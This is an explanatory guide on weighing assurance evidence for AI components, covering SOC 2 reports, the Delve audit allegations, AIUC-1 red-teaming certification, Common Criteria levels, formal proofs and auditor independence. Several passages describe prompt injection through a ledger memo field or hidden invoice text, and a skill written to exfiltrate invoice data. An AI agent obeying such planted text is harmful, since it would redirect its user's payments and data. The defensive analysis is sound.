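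## Reading a SOC 2 report

The invoice model's weights are public, but the company cannot inspect the machines that run the start-up's MCP server. The start-up instead offers its SOC 2 report, which gives a certified public accountant's opinion on the start-up's controls, the rules and technical measures it uses to run its service properly. The accountant judges these controls against the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the supplier decides which of the other four to add.

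No regulator requires a SOC 2 report, but ControlForge's *SOC 2* (2026), a vendor's guide, calls it effectively mandatory for established firms that sell hosted software to large US companies. Some suppliers therefore care more about having the report than about being examined.

Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, another vendor's page, explains that a Type 1 report concerns the design of the controls and a Type 2 report concerns whether they operated effectively over a period. Suppose the start-up has a rule that a second engineer must approve every code change before release. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists on a given date and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also picks changes from a period such as the year to 30 June 2026 and looks for the approval on each. A supplier can write good rules the week before a Type 1 examination, but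 for Type 2 it also needs months of records, which are harder to produce quickly without forging them.

### From the opinion to the tests

The auditor's opinion usually comes near the front. An unqualified opinion is the good result and means that the auditor found the start-up's description of its system fair and its controls adequate to meet its commitments to customers. In a qualified opinion, the auditor makes an exception for some part. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the description or the controls fall short overall. An auditor who could not get enough evidence disclaims an opinion. The company should note the exact name of the system and the dates, because the opinion covers only that system and those dates.

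Next to the opinion is management's assertion, a self-attestation by the start-up's managers that the description is fair and the controls work.

The start-up also writes the system description, which needs the most careful reading because the start-up can narrow the scope there. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises buyers to check that the scope covers the specific systems, services and locations they rely on. For the invoice company, the description should name the hosted MCP server. If it covers only the start-up's web application, the report may still help the company judge the staff and offices that both products share.

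Two lists in the description further limit the auditor's opinion. One names subcontractors whose controls the auditor did not examine, typically including the cloud provider that hosts the service. The company can ask for that provider's report. The start-up might also send ledger text to an outside model for summarising, and a buyer who skips the list might not learn that another firm sees the data.

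The second list contains the controls the auditor assumes the customer operates. For this server, these probably include keeping the access credentials secret and cancelling them when a clerk leaves. If the company's agent leaks its credentials, a stranger can read the ledger even if every control at the start-up works as described.

The longest part of a Type 2 report is a table of controls, the auditor's test of each, and the result. KPMG warns about tests that rely mainly on inquiry, which means asking staff whether they carry out the control. Inspecting records or repeating the procedure gives better evidence. KPMG also warns against a "test of one", such as inspecting a single security alert, which proves that the monitoring tool produces alerts but not that anybody dealt with them throughout the year. KPMG sells SOC 2 audits and gains if buyers distrust cheap ones, but a reader can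 check for both problems without hiring anyone.

When a control fails a test, the auditor lists an exception. An auditor can list several exceptions and still give an unqualified opinion, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss them. KPMG suggests that a buyer can learn more from a thoughtful report with findings than from a clean one. That is plausible, since an auditor who records failures has at least looked for them.

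### How much 25 clean samples prove

Auditors rarely examine every instance of a control. If they pick instances at random, the chance that all of them pass follows the same formula as for clean sandbox runs. A control that fails 5% of the time has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of showing no failures in a sample of 25.

| Instances tested | Control fails 1% of the time | Fails 5% | Fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
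| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |

The auditor chooses the sample size; the Trust Services Criteria don't set one. Following a convention from financial auditing, firms often test about 25 instances of a control that operates many times a day and one instance of a control that operates once a year. Many reports mention "a sample" without giving its size, so the buyer may have to ask.

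If a sound control always passes, 25 clean samples favor a sound control over one that fails 10% of the time by a likelihood ratio of about 14. The ratio falls to 3.6 for a control that fails 5% of the time and to only 1.3 for one that fails 1%. A 1% failure rate can still matter. If a start-up releases 1,000 changes a year and review is the control that fails, ten changes go out unreviewed, and any of them could remove the check on who may read a ledger.

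One exception in a sample of 25 is a failure rate of 4%, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 18%. The company should look for what caused the exception and what the start-up did about it.

At small suppliers, auditors have few instances of some controls to sample. Suppose eight people left the start-up during the year, one of them kept a working account, and the auditor checked two of the eight. The auditor would have a 75% chance of missing the working account.

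The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor samples from a complete list. KPMG gives the example of a compliance tool that confirms encryption only for the databases it monitors, though the organisation may have others. A start-up that leaves emergency changes off its list of code changes will pass no matter how many listed changes the auditor samples. Good auditors take the list directly from the system that records the changes or check it against another source, and a buyer can ask which the auditor did.

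### What the start-up's report supports

The company claims that release 3.2 of the server prevents the start-up's other customers from accessing the company's ledger records. A typical Type 2 report gives better evidence on some related questions than on this claim.

| Question about the server | What a typical Type 2 report offers |
|---|---|
| Can any employee open a customer's ledger? | Tests of who has access to live data and whether leavers lose it |
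| Could somebody release a change without review? | Tests of approvals on a sample of changes |
| Does release 3.2 keep customers' records apart? | Little, unless a listed control tests exactly this |
| Can text in a ledger record mislead an agent? | Usually nothing |
| Will the model enter the right account? | Nothing |

The report is therefore most useful for a second claim the company might write, about the start-up's own staff reading the ledger. The evidence on code review helps the original claim indirectly, because two engineers are less likely than one to release a version that fails to check credentials, though both may overlook the same mistake. The company should search the table of tests for a control on separating customers, and ask for the latest penetration test report, in which hired testers describe their attempts to break in. The company's own test with two trial accounts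 would also bear on the claim more directly than most of the table.

Dates may rule out even the indirect evidence. The claim is about protocol version 2026-07-28, and a report for the year to 30 June 2026 ends before the start-up ran that version. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since the audit. The supplier writes this letter, not the auditor, and here it would be false because the server's way of tracking a workflow changed with the protocol.

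The last two questions in the table concern harm that can occur even when every control works. Suppose a vendor uses the memo field of a past payment to write that its bank details have changed and future payments should go to a new account. The server returns the record unaltered to the right customer, and the agent may act on the memo. The start-up's access controls and code reviews don't affect whether it does. An auditor could examine whether the start-up restricts who may edit its tool descriptions, but a description approved by an authorised employee can still cause a model to behave badly.

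### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, which sells software for preparing for SOC 2 and similar audits, of faking compliance for its customers. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) says that the writer's employer was a customer and that users at other client companies helped with the investigation. The investigation began after clients received an email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports.

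DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real verification. The post describes forms already filled in with invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to DeepDelver, customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work. The post says the page for the writer's company claimed a penetration test when the company had run only an automated scan.

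IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of leaked SOC 2 reports that found nearly identical language in 493 of 494, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. IANS also relays the allegation that conclusions existed before the periods they covered had ended.

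Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS, Delve says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that customers can choose their auditors, and that the supposed evidence consisted of standard templates. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes Delve as saying "We have never signed an audit report" and reports that it blamed a targeted cyberattack and misrepresentation of internal data. The consultancy blog Development Corporate reports that Accorp, one of the audit firms DeepDelver named, has denied any affiliation with Delve.

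Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reported that technology firms were distancing themselves from Delve. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* relayed accounts that the start-up investor Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave its programme. Neither step is an official finding that any report was false.

Identical wording is fairly weak evidence of fraud. The AICPA publishes model wording for auditors' opinions, so honest opinions look much alike, and Delve's explanation about templates could account for much of the remaining similarity. A conclusion drafted before testing does no harm if the auditor is willing to change it afterwards. Templates are a poorer explanation for identical findings about different companies. Infinity Compliance reports the allegation that the reports consistently showed no security incidents, staff changes or operational problems. If that is accurate, the findings are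 hard to believe, because hundreds of growing technology companies are unlikely to have all gone a year without any of these.

Lawyers writing for Workplace Privacy Report suspect that such practices are not the norm, but say there is no way to tell how widespread they are. Even a small share of auditors who sign without testing would make a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose a control fails 10% of the time at every supplier whose claim is false, honest auditors test samples of 25, and one in five of those suppliers finds an auditor who tests nothing. About 7% of the false claims that are tested would pass, as would all of the untested ones, so about 26% of false claims would pass overall. The likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 14 to about 3.9. Raising the honest auditors' samples to 60 would bring it back up only to about 5. At that point, a buyer learns more by checking the auditor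 than by asking for a larger sample.

### Signs that a reader could have checked

Someone with only one report could not have known that hundreds of others shared its wording, or when the auditor wrote the conclusions. But some of the alleged problems would have left signs that an ordinary customer could follow up.

| Sign | How to check it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A system description that would fit any company | Look for the product's real parts, and search other suppliers' reports for the same sentences | Shared templates for general matters such as hiring |
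| A year without incidents or staff changes | Compare it with outage notices, job adverts and the buyer's own experience | A very small supplier |
| A security measure with no document behind it | Ask for the document, such as the penetration test report | The supplier shares only summaries |
| Tests that consist mostly of asking staff | Read the auditor's test of each important control | Some controls leave few records |
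| An auditor with close ties to the compliance software vendor | Ask both firms about the relationship in writing | A referral arrangement that the auditor manages properly |

IANS further suggests asking what standing the auditor has with the AICPA, whether it has a physical presence in the United States, and how many clients it audits each year. A firm with ten staff and 500 clients cannot spend long on each. IANS also recommends asking what the auditor receives from the software vendor, and at what stage. If the auditor receives a finished draft, the buyer should ask who designed the tests.

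Price is another clue, though it doesn't appear in the report. DeepDelver says that Delve lowered its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 in negotiations, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour.

The start-up in the invoice example should be able to answer all this in a day or two, though a delay proves little. If an answer contradicts the report, that is a reason to treat the whole report as self-attestation.

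### The AICPA's proposals

The profession has responded partly by scrutinizing auditors more closely. KPMG notes that in 2026 the AICPA issued guidance on risks in how firms perform SOC 2 audits. The guidance is for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, and of the profession's measures it most directly addresses auditors who sign without testing.

The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria themselves. Umesh reports that the AICPA's October 2026 draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some and add others. Its new "points of focus" include AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and training data management. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may adopt them earlier.

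This goes further than the previous revision, in which the AICPA updated the points of focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022). But points of focus are considerations, not requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that under the existing guidance, a supplier's controls need not address every point of focus, and the supplier and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Unless that changes, the start-up could receive a clean report under the new criteria even if nobody had tested how its server handles manipulated text. The company would still have to look for such a test in the table.

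A second draft concerns what suppliers must disclose. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in November that the AICPA wanted comments on its rules for describing a service organisation's system. These rules matter as much as the criteria for buyers of AI components, because a reader can't tell what the auditor examined unless the description identifies the models and tools in the service.

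### Adding AIUC-1 to SOC 2

The AICPA has also turned to AIUC-1, an outside standard that deals directly with AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The two bodies describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025.

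AIUC-1 contains more than 50 controls on safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it covers risks outside SOC 2's scope, such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, where hidden or hostile text takes over an agent's instructions. An accredited audit firm collects evidence and writes the report each year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, which lets certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, describes these tests as red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent to find out what makes it misbehave.

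Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. According to Schellman, the process begins with choosing which agents to assess, usually the riskiest first. AIUC's team then looks for gaps in the applicant's policies, safeguards and testing, and the applicant closes them before certification. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

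Repeated attacks on a working agent are closer to what the invoice company needs than a sample of approval records. The results also stay more current, since a certificate holder has to be tested again within three months. But the early search for gaps lets the applicant rehearse with the organisation that will test it. This makes the agent safer if the applicant fixes the underlying weakness, but if it only learns to block the attacks that AIUC tried, a pass becomes weaker evidence, as it does when a publisher practises on a public scanner. How much weaker depends on how different the later attacks are. Sensiba says that the standard changes every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents, which should help if the attacks change too.

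Zeltser's main objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, all at once. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if a certified agent caused damage. This is somewhat convincing for agents that AIUC insures, but less so for any that it certifies without insuring.

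Early results are hard to interpret. CFO Dive reports that KPMG obtained the certification for one of its agents and that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. To judge that result, a buyer would need to know how many attacks the testers tried, what kinds they used and what minor faults they found.

The supplier also has much freedom over scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. The start-up might certify a bookkeeping assistant that it sells alongside its MCP server. The attacks would test that assistant with the model and standing instructions the start-up chose, while the invoice company connects the same server to a different model that can enter payments. The company should therefore ask for the model version, tools and data flows in the certified agent, and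 for the results of the latest quarterly test. If the assistant reads the ledger through the same server, the company should also try the attacks that used text in ledger records on its own agent.

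## Using a product evaluation under the Common Criteria

An evaluation under the Common Criteria covers one version of one product, so it is closer to the claims the invoice company wrote than a SOC 2 report, which mostly covers how a company runs a service. Certificates typically go to smart cards, network equipment and operating systems, and a free invoice skill is unlikely to get one. But the scheme has run for more than 25 years, long enough to show how effective graded evidence is and how suppliers shape it.

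### From a security target to a certificate

The supplier first writes a security target, the document that fixes what a laboratory will evaluate. According to *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013), it describes the product, the security problem, and the objectives for the product and its surroundings. It also contains functional requirements, which state what the product must do, such as recording who opened a file, and assurance requirements, which state how the laboratory will gain confidence that the product does it. The supplier also decides which parts of the product to include in the evaluation.

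The supplier pays a licensed laboratory to check that the security target is consistent and then test the product against it. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the time at months or even years.

Countries that have signed a recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates up to a set level. In 2007, when Route Fifty's *Under attack* described the scheme, the limit was EAL4, the fourth of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. Since 2014 the general limit has been EAL2, although members accept certificates up to EAL4 for products evaluated against requirements they developed together.

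A protection profile is a template of shared requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. If two firewalls meet the same profile, a buyer can compare them. A supplier that doesn't use a profile picks its own requirements, so its certificate may have little in common with a competitor's.

Buyers will see certificates under two versions of the standard for some years. No new evaluation can start under the old version after 31 December 2026, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the testing laboratory atsec. The levels have barely changed. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published in April, keeps all seven and lists only updated terminology and corrected mistakes as its main changes.

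### What each level adds

Common Criteria (2022) defines its assurance levels by the evidence the laboratory examines. Each level keeps or tightens every requirement of the level below it.

| Level | Main additions | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against the product's documentation, possible without the supplier's help | Basic |
| EAL2 | A basic design description, the supplier's test results and a vulnerability analysis | Basic |
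| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage and controls on the supplier's development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | A more detailed design and the source code of the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A modular design, described in a semi-formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies and a simpler, layered design | High |
| EAL7 | A formal design, a proof that it matches the specification, and a repeat of all the supplier's tests | High |

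A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the supplier added requirements from outside the level. EAL4 is the highest level that suppliers can probably afford for a product they have already built.

The last column depends on a points system. According to a guide by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the laboratory scores each possible attack on five factors: the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the product, their access to it, and their equipment. Attacks that score up to 9 points are rated basic, and those that score 10 to 13 are rated enhanced-basic.

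Suppose an expert (6 points) could exploit a flaw within two weeks (2 points) by modifying an existing tool (4 points), using only public information and with unlimited access to the product. The attack scores 12 points. A laboratory that knows about the flaw can still correctly pass the product at EAL3, where it has to resist only basic attacks, but the product would fail at EAL4.

The score can also fall after the evaluation. If somebody publishes a ready-made tool that a proficient person can use in a day, the same attack scores 3, and the product would now fail at every level, but its existing certificate doesn't change.

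The evaluation results may not cover harder attacks. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), explains that the vulnerability analysis used at EAL2 and EAL3 does not consider attacks that need moderate or higher attack potential.

A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that the laboratory examined more and, from EAL4 upwards, assumed a stronger attacker. It does not mean that the product has more security features or is safer. An EAL2 firewall with good functional requirements could protect a network better than an EAL4 firewall whose security target omits most of them. Route Fifty reported that the US certification body warned against relying on the level alone.

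Even at EAL1, a Common Criteria evaluation requires the laboratory to test the product, and EAL4 requires access to source code. Some critics therefore go too far, such as Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who told Route Fifty that evaluations test the paperwork and not the product.

### Windows 2000 and the friendly network

Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. In an interview that Microsoft published, Mike Nash, one of its vice presidents, said no other operating system had achieved as high an evaluation across as broad a set of real-world scenarios.

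*Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US certification body NIAP, assumes that customers will use the system in "a relatively benign environment". It also assumes that administrators are competent and honest, that outsiders cannot physically reach the machines, and that every computer on the network follows the same security rules under one management. Most companies connected Windows 2000 to the internet, which put them outside those assumptions.

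Microsoft had taken these conditions from a protection profile, NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which assumes "non-hostile and well-managed" users and aims to stop accidental or casual attempts to break security. The profile is not meant for systems that need protection against determined, well-funded attackers. It also has no requirements about whether to trust external systems.

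Testing a product to EAL4 against this profile mostly gives deeper evidence that it suits an office with fairly friendly users, although the laboratory did not assume that everyone would behave. NIAP's report says that users may try to get around the controls. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation" in how the standard's community describes its levels. For example, the profile says that it suits a "moderate" level of risk.

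Janovsky and colleagues give a more extreme example, a network camera whose certification report states that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, the part most buyers would worry about.

A false statement in a security target can lead a laboratory to fail the product, but an unrealistic assumption usually removes a threat from the evaluation. A buyer should therefore read the assumptions before the assurance level and identify any that do not hold in its own environment. If the certificate's value depends on one of those assumptions, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance level.

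### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software compared each product's name, version and manufacturer with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

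The software linked 362 certified products to 3,114 known flaws. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product's certification date. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between assurance level and the flaws that became public while a certificate was valid. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that a higher level always goes with a lower value.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
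|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Flaw handling after release | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with higher EALs had less severe flaws on average, but not noticeably fewer. The link with severity is modest. The study can't show that evaluation caused it, because suppliers that pay for a high level may also be more careful or make simpler products.

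The counts are weaker evidence than the severity figures. The software found a database entry for only 13% of certificates, so many products with no recorded flaw may simply have gone unmatched. Popular products also attract more researchers, who find more flaws. The counts also include flaws anywhere in a product, so some were probably in parts that the supplier had left out of the evaluation.

The researchers excluded smart cards from this analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. This matters because smart cards and their chips often have high levels, and some of the best-known failures of certified products involve them:

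- *ROCA* (2017) was a fault in how Infineon chips generated keys, which let attackers work out a private key from the public one. Estonia's national identity cards were among the products affected. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates to the flaw directly and found 119 more that referred to those 16.
- *TPM-Fail* and *Minerva* (both 2019) let attackers recover signing keys by measuring how long a chip or card took to sign. In the Minerva case, the certified code on the chip offered both protected functions and faster unprotected ones, and the card's maker had probably used the fast ones by mistake.
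- *Titan* (2021) allowed attackers to copy a Google security key by measuring the electromagnetic signals from its NXP chip.

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, a similar attack on Infineon's cryptographic library that requires physical access to the device and specialised equipment. The flaw it exploits had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations. The evaluations covered related products, and the laboratories probably used similar methods, so they were not 80 independent chances to find the flaw.

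These cases show that a buyer can't treat even the highest evaluation levels as proof that a chip is free of serious flaws. High-level evaluation may still be useful, since nobody knows how many flaws laboratories found and suppliers fixed before certification. The Minerva case also shows that a certified part can be sound and still be unsafe in the way another supplier uses it, which matters to anyone who assembles AI components.

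### Gaps in the argument

Graydon and Kelly looked for weaknesses in the standard itself. They wrote out the argument implicit in an evaluation, from each document and test up to the conclusion that the product protects its users' assets, and criticised each step. They found 173 possible issues, but discarded 52 that reflected their own errors in writing out the argument. Of the remaining 121, they classed 60 as missing or inadequate evidence, 28 as misleading or inadequate explanation, and 33 as other problems, mainly vagueness.

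The standard had several gaps. It required tests of every major part of the product at the middle levels, but it never required the supplier to measure how much of the code those tests had run, so a hidden branch could go untested. The source code had to be complete enough to build the product, but the laboratory did not need full evidence that the supplier had built the delivered product from it. The supplier also had to explain why its chosen assurance requirements were suitable, but almost any consistent explanation was enough.

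The review's criticisms came from one researcher with no particular expertise in security, and an issue in the argument isn't a demonstrated failure. The review also did not cover the separate manual for laboratories, which may answer some of the criticisms, and the 2022 revision may have settled others. A buyer can still use the gaps it found to decide what to ask a laboratory, starting with whether the laboratory rebuilt the product from the source code it had read.

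### Three replies to the critics

Shared protection profiles limit a supplier's freedom to choose flattering requirements. However, an older study, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, found that on average only 14% of certified products conformed to a profile, and the number of functional requirements varied considerably even among those. The 2022 version of the Common Criteria addresses this with "exact conformance", under which an evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the profile. This makes certificates easier to compare, but it doesn't correct a profile whose assumptions are too mild, such as the one used for Windows 2000.

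Suppliers can also add requirements for handling flaws after release. The Windows 2000 evaluation included the most demanding of these. Such requirements are sensible, since every large product will have flaws, but the sec-certs figures show no association between them and fewer or milder flaws. One innocent explanation is that suppliers with good procedures publish more of the flaws they find.

The European Union has gone further with the EUCC, its certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The scheme has issued certificates since February 2025 and replaced member states' national schemes, which had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way. Its two grades, "substantial" and "high", depend on how demanding the vulnerability analysis was, not on the overall EAL. The grade is a better summary for buyers than the EAL because it at least refers to an attacker. Certificates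 normally last no more than five years, and their holders must monitor their products for new vulnerabilities and assess the impact.

Under the EUCC, the supplier still writes the security target and can therefore keep its scope narrow. The detailed guidance is also written for products that laboratories already know. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has annexes on tachographs and smart meters. A laboratory scoring attacks on a skill for an AI agent would have much less experience to draw on.

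### Proof as evidence

EAL7 requires formal verification, which replaces some testing with mathematical proof. The supplier writes a specification in a formal language, then proves that its design meets it for every possible input. In the strongest form of this evidence, a program called a proof checker confirms each step. The proof therefore covers even a rare trigger that thousands of sandbox runs would probably miss.

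Janovsky and colleagues note that the proof required at the highest levels of the Common Criteria doesn't extend to the code itself, and Graydon and Kelly found that suppliers did not have to use an automatic checker. A buyer who sees "formally verified" should ask whether the proof covers the code and which program, if any, checked it.

A machine-checked proof resists gaming unusually well. A dishonest supplier can practise on a scanner until a malicious skill passes, but practice doesn't help anyone prove a false statement, unless the checker has a bug. The supplier can instead prove a true statement that is weaker than the one the buyer needs. For the invoice script, there are several ways to do this:

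- The specification forbids network connections, but the script copies account numbers into a folder that another program uploads.
- The proof assumes that every invoice is well formed, and the theft starts when one is not.
- The proof covers the script, and the instruction to send the data is in the prose.
- Two assumptions contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the checker will accept a proof that the script is safe even if it isn't.

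Formal verification has been rare mainly because it takes so much labor. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, gave the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took about 20 person-years. He expects AI to greatly reduce the labor of writing proofs, because a checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who or what wrote it. He expects people to be left with the harder job of getting the specification right.

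*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) supports the first half of this prediction. Language models had to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving. On an easier test, in which models only had to complete proofs in Dafny, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

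The tasks were mostly small, and the benchmark did not measure cost. But a failed attempt uses only computing time, so a success rate of 82% already removes most of the human labour of writing such proofs. The models tested are also more than a year old.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the work of deciding what to prove. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but a buyer has to write one or read the supplier's. For a forty-line script, that could take an engineer as long as reading the script. Proof is more useful for a long program with a short specification, such as the part of the start-up's server that controls which customer may read a record.

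### A security target for the invoice skill

The invoice company can use the form of a security target without paying for an evaluation. Its engineer might write this outline:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 1.4 of the invoice skill, identified by its folder hash: one instruction file and one script. The agent, the model and the library that reads PDF files are outside the target |
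| Threats | The publisher wrote the skill to steal invoice data. A vendor sends a PDF file designed to take control of the script |
| Assumptions | The operating system and the PDF library work as documented. The agent has ordinary network access |
| Security objective | No invoice data reaches an outside address because of the skill |
| Requirements for the script | It reads only the invoice it receives, writes only the file of totals, makes no network connections and starts no other programs |
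| Requirements for the instructions | They direct the agent to run the script and enter its results, and to do nothing else with the data |
| Evidence | A full reading of both files, tests of every branch in the script, and sandbox runs with the company's own model |

The line about network access is the most important one to keep. If the publisher wrote the security target, it could assume that the agent has no network access. Any skill would then meet the objective, even one written to steal data, and the evaluation would be worthless to a company whose agent is online. The company should also ask why the PDF library is excluded from the evaluation. Excluding it keeps the work manageable, but a malicious file from a vendor would attack that library first.

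The scheme doesn't fit this claim well, because the publisher is the adversary and a laboratory normally relies on the supplier for the target and the design documents. The profile that Windows 2000 followed did not fully address malicious developers. Below EAL4 the laboratory would not even have to read the script, so the outline requires a full reading at every level. One of the gaps that Graydon and Kelly found does not arise here, because the hash confirms that the agent runs the same script that the engineer reads.

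The requirements for the script are precise enough to test or even prove, but those for the instructions are not, because the effect of the instructions depends on the model. The company would therefore have to name the model in the security target.

### Why a model doesn't fit

The same outline doesn't work for the invoice model, because nobody can write a complete specification of what it should do. A formal version of "enter the right account" would have to define the right account for every possible scan, layout, language and handwritten correction. The company uses a model because it can't write such rules. Under the standard, EAL7 also suits only products with "tightly focused security functionality", and a general-purpose language model is close to the opposite.

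The documents that the higher assurance levels require do not exist for a model. From EAL5 up, the supplier must show a modular design so that the laboratory can trace each security function to the part that carries it out. Training doesn't produce such a design. The laboratory could read the code that runs the model, but that code would be the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

The scheme's pass mark is also stricter than the company's claim. A stranger needs no expertise, special equipment or inside knowledge to put white text in an invoice, so a successful attack would score close to 0 on IPA's scale. One success would then be enough to fail the model at every level, even though the claim allows wrong payments for up to 1 in 1,000 such invoices. A supplier that still wanted a certificate could easily avoid this failure by assuming that invoices contain no hidden instructions.

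The company can still specify the parts around the model. For example, the payment tool's check against the vendor register is a complete rule, short and simple enough to verify by eye and to prove correct. The check protects the company only if the model has no other way to make a payment and cannot edit the register.

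## Checking the auditor's access and independence

Auditors can call themselves independent under very different arrangements. Governments license the laboratories that evaluate products under the Common Criteria, but the supplier pays the laboratory. The start-up in the invoice example chose and pays the accounting firm that issued its SOC 2 report. A buyer can learn more by asking six questions about any audit.

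| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | Somebody other than the supplier | The supplier, after approaching several firms |
| Who paid? | A fund, an insurer or the buyers, at a fee fixed in advance | The supplier, which also provides much of the auditor's income |
| What could the auditor see? | Systems and records that the auditor selected | Documents that the supplier selected |
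| Who set the scope? | The auditor, with freedom to widen it | The supplier, which left out the riskiest part |
| Could the supplier block publication? | No, or the auditor must confirm that any published summary is fair | Yes, so buyers see only good reports |
| Who checks the auditor? | A body that repeats some of the work and can withdraw accreditation | Nobody |

The start-up's report does poorly on most of these, because the start-up also set the scope and could have withheld a bad report. The report may still be true, but the auditor had reasons to be lenient. An experiment in India measured how much such reasons can matter.

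### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Even with these safeguards, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

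Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
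- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, many of them just below it. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

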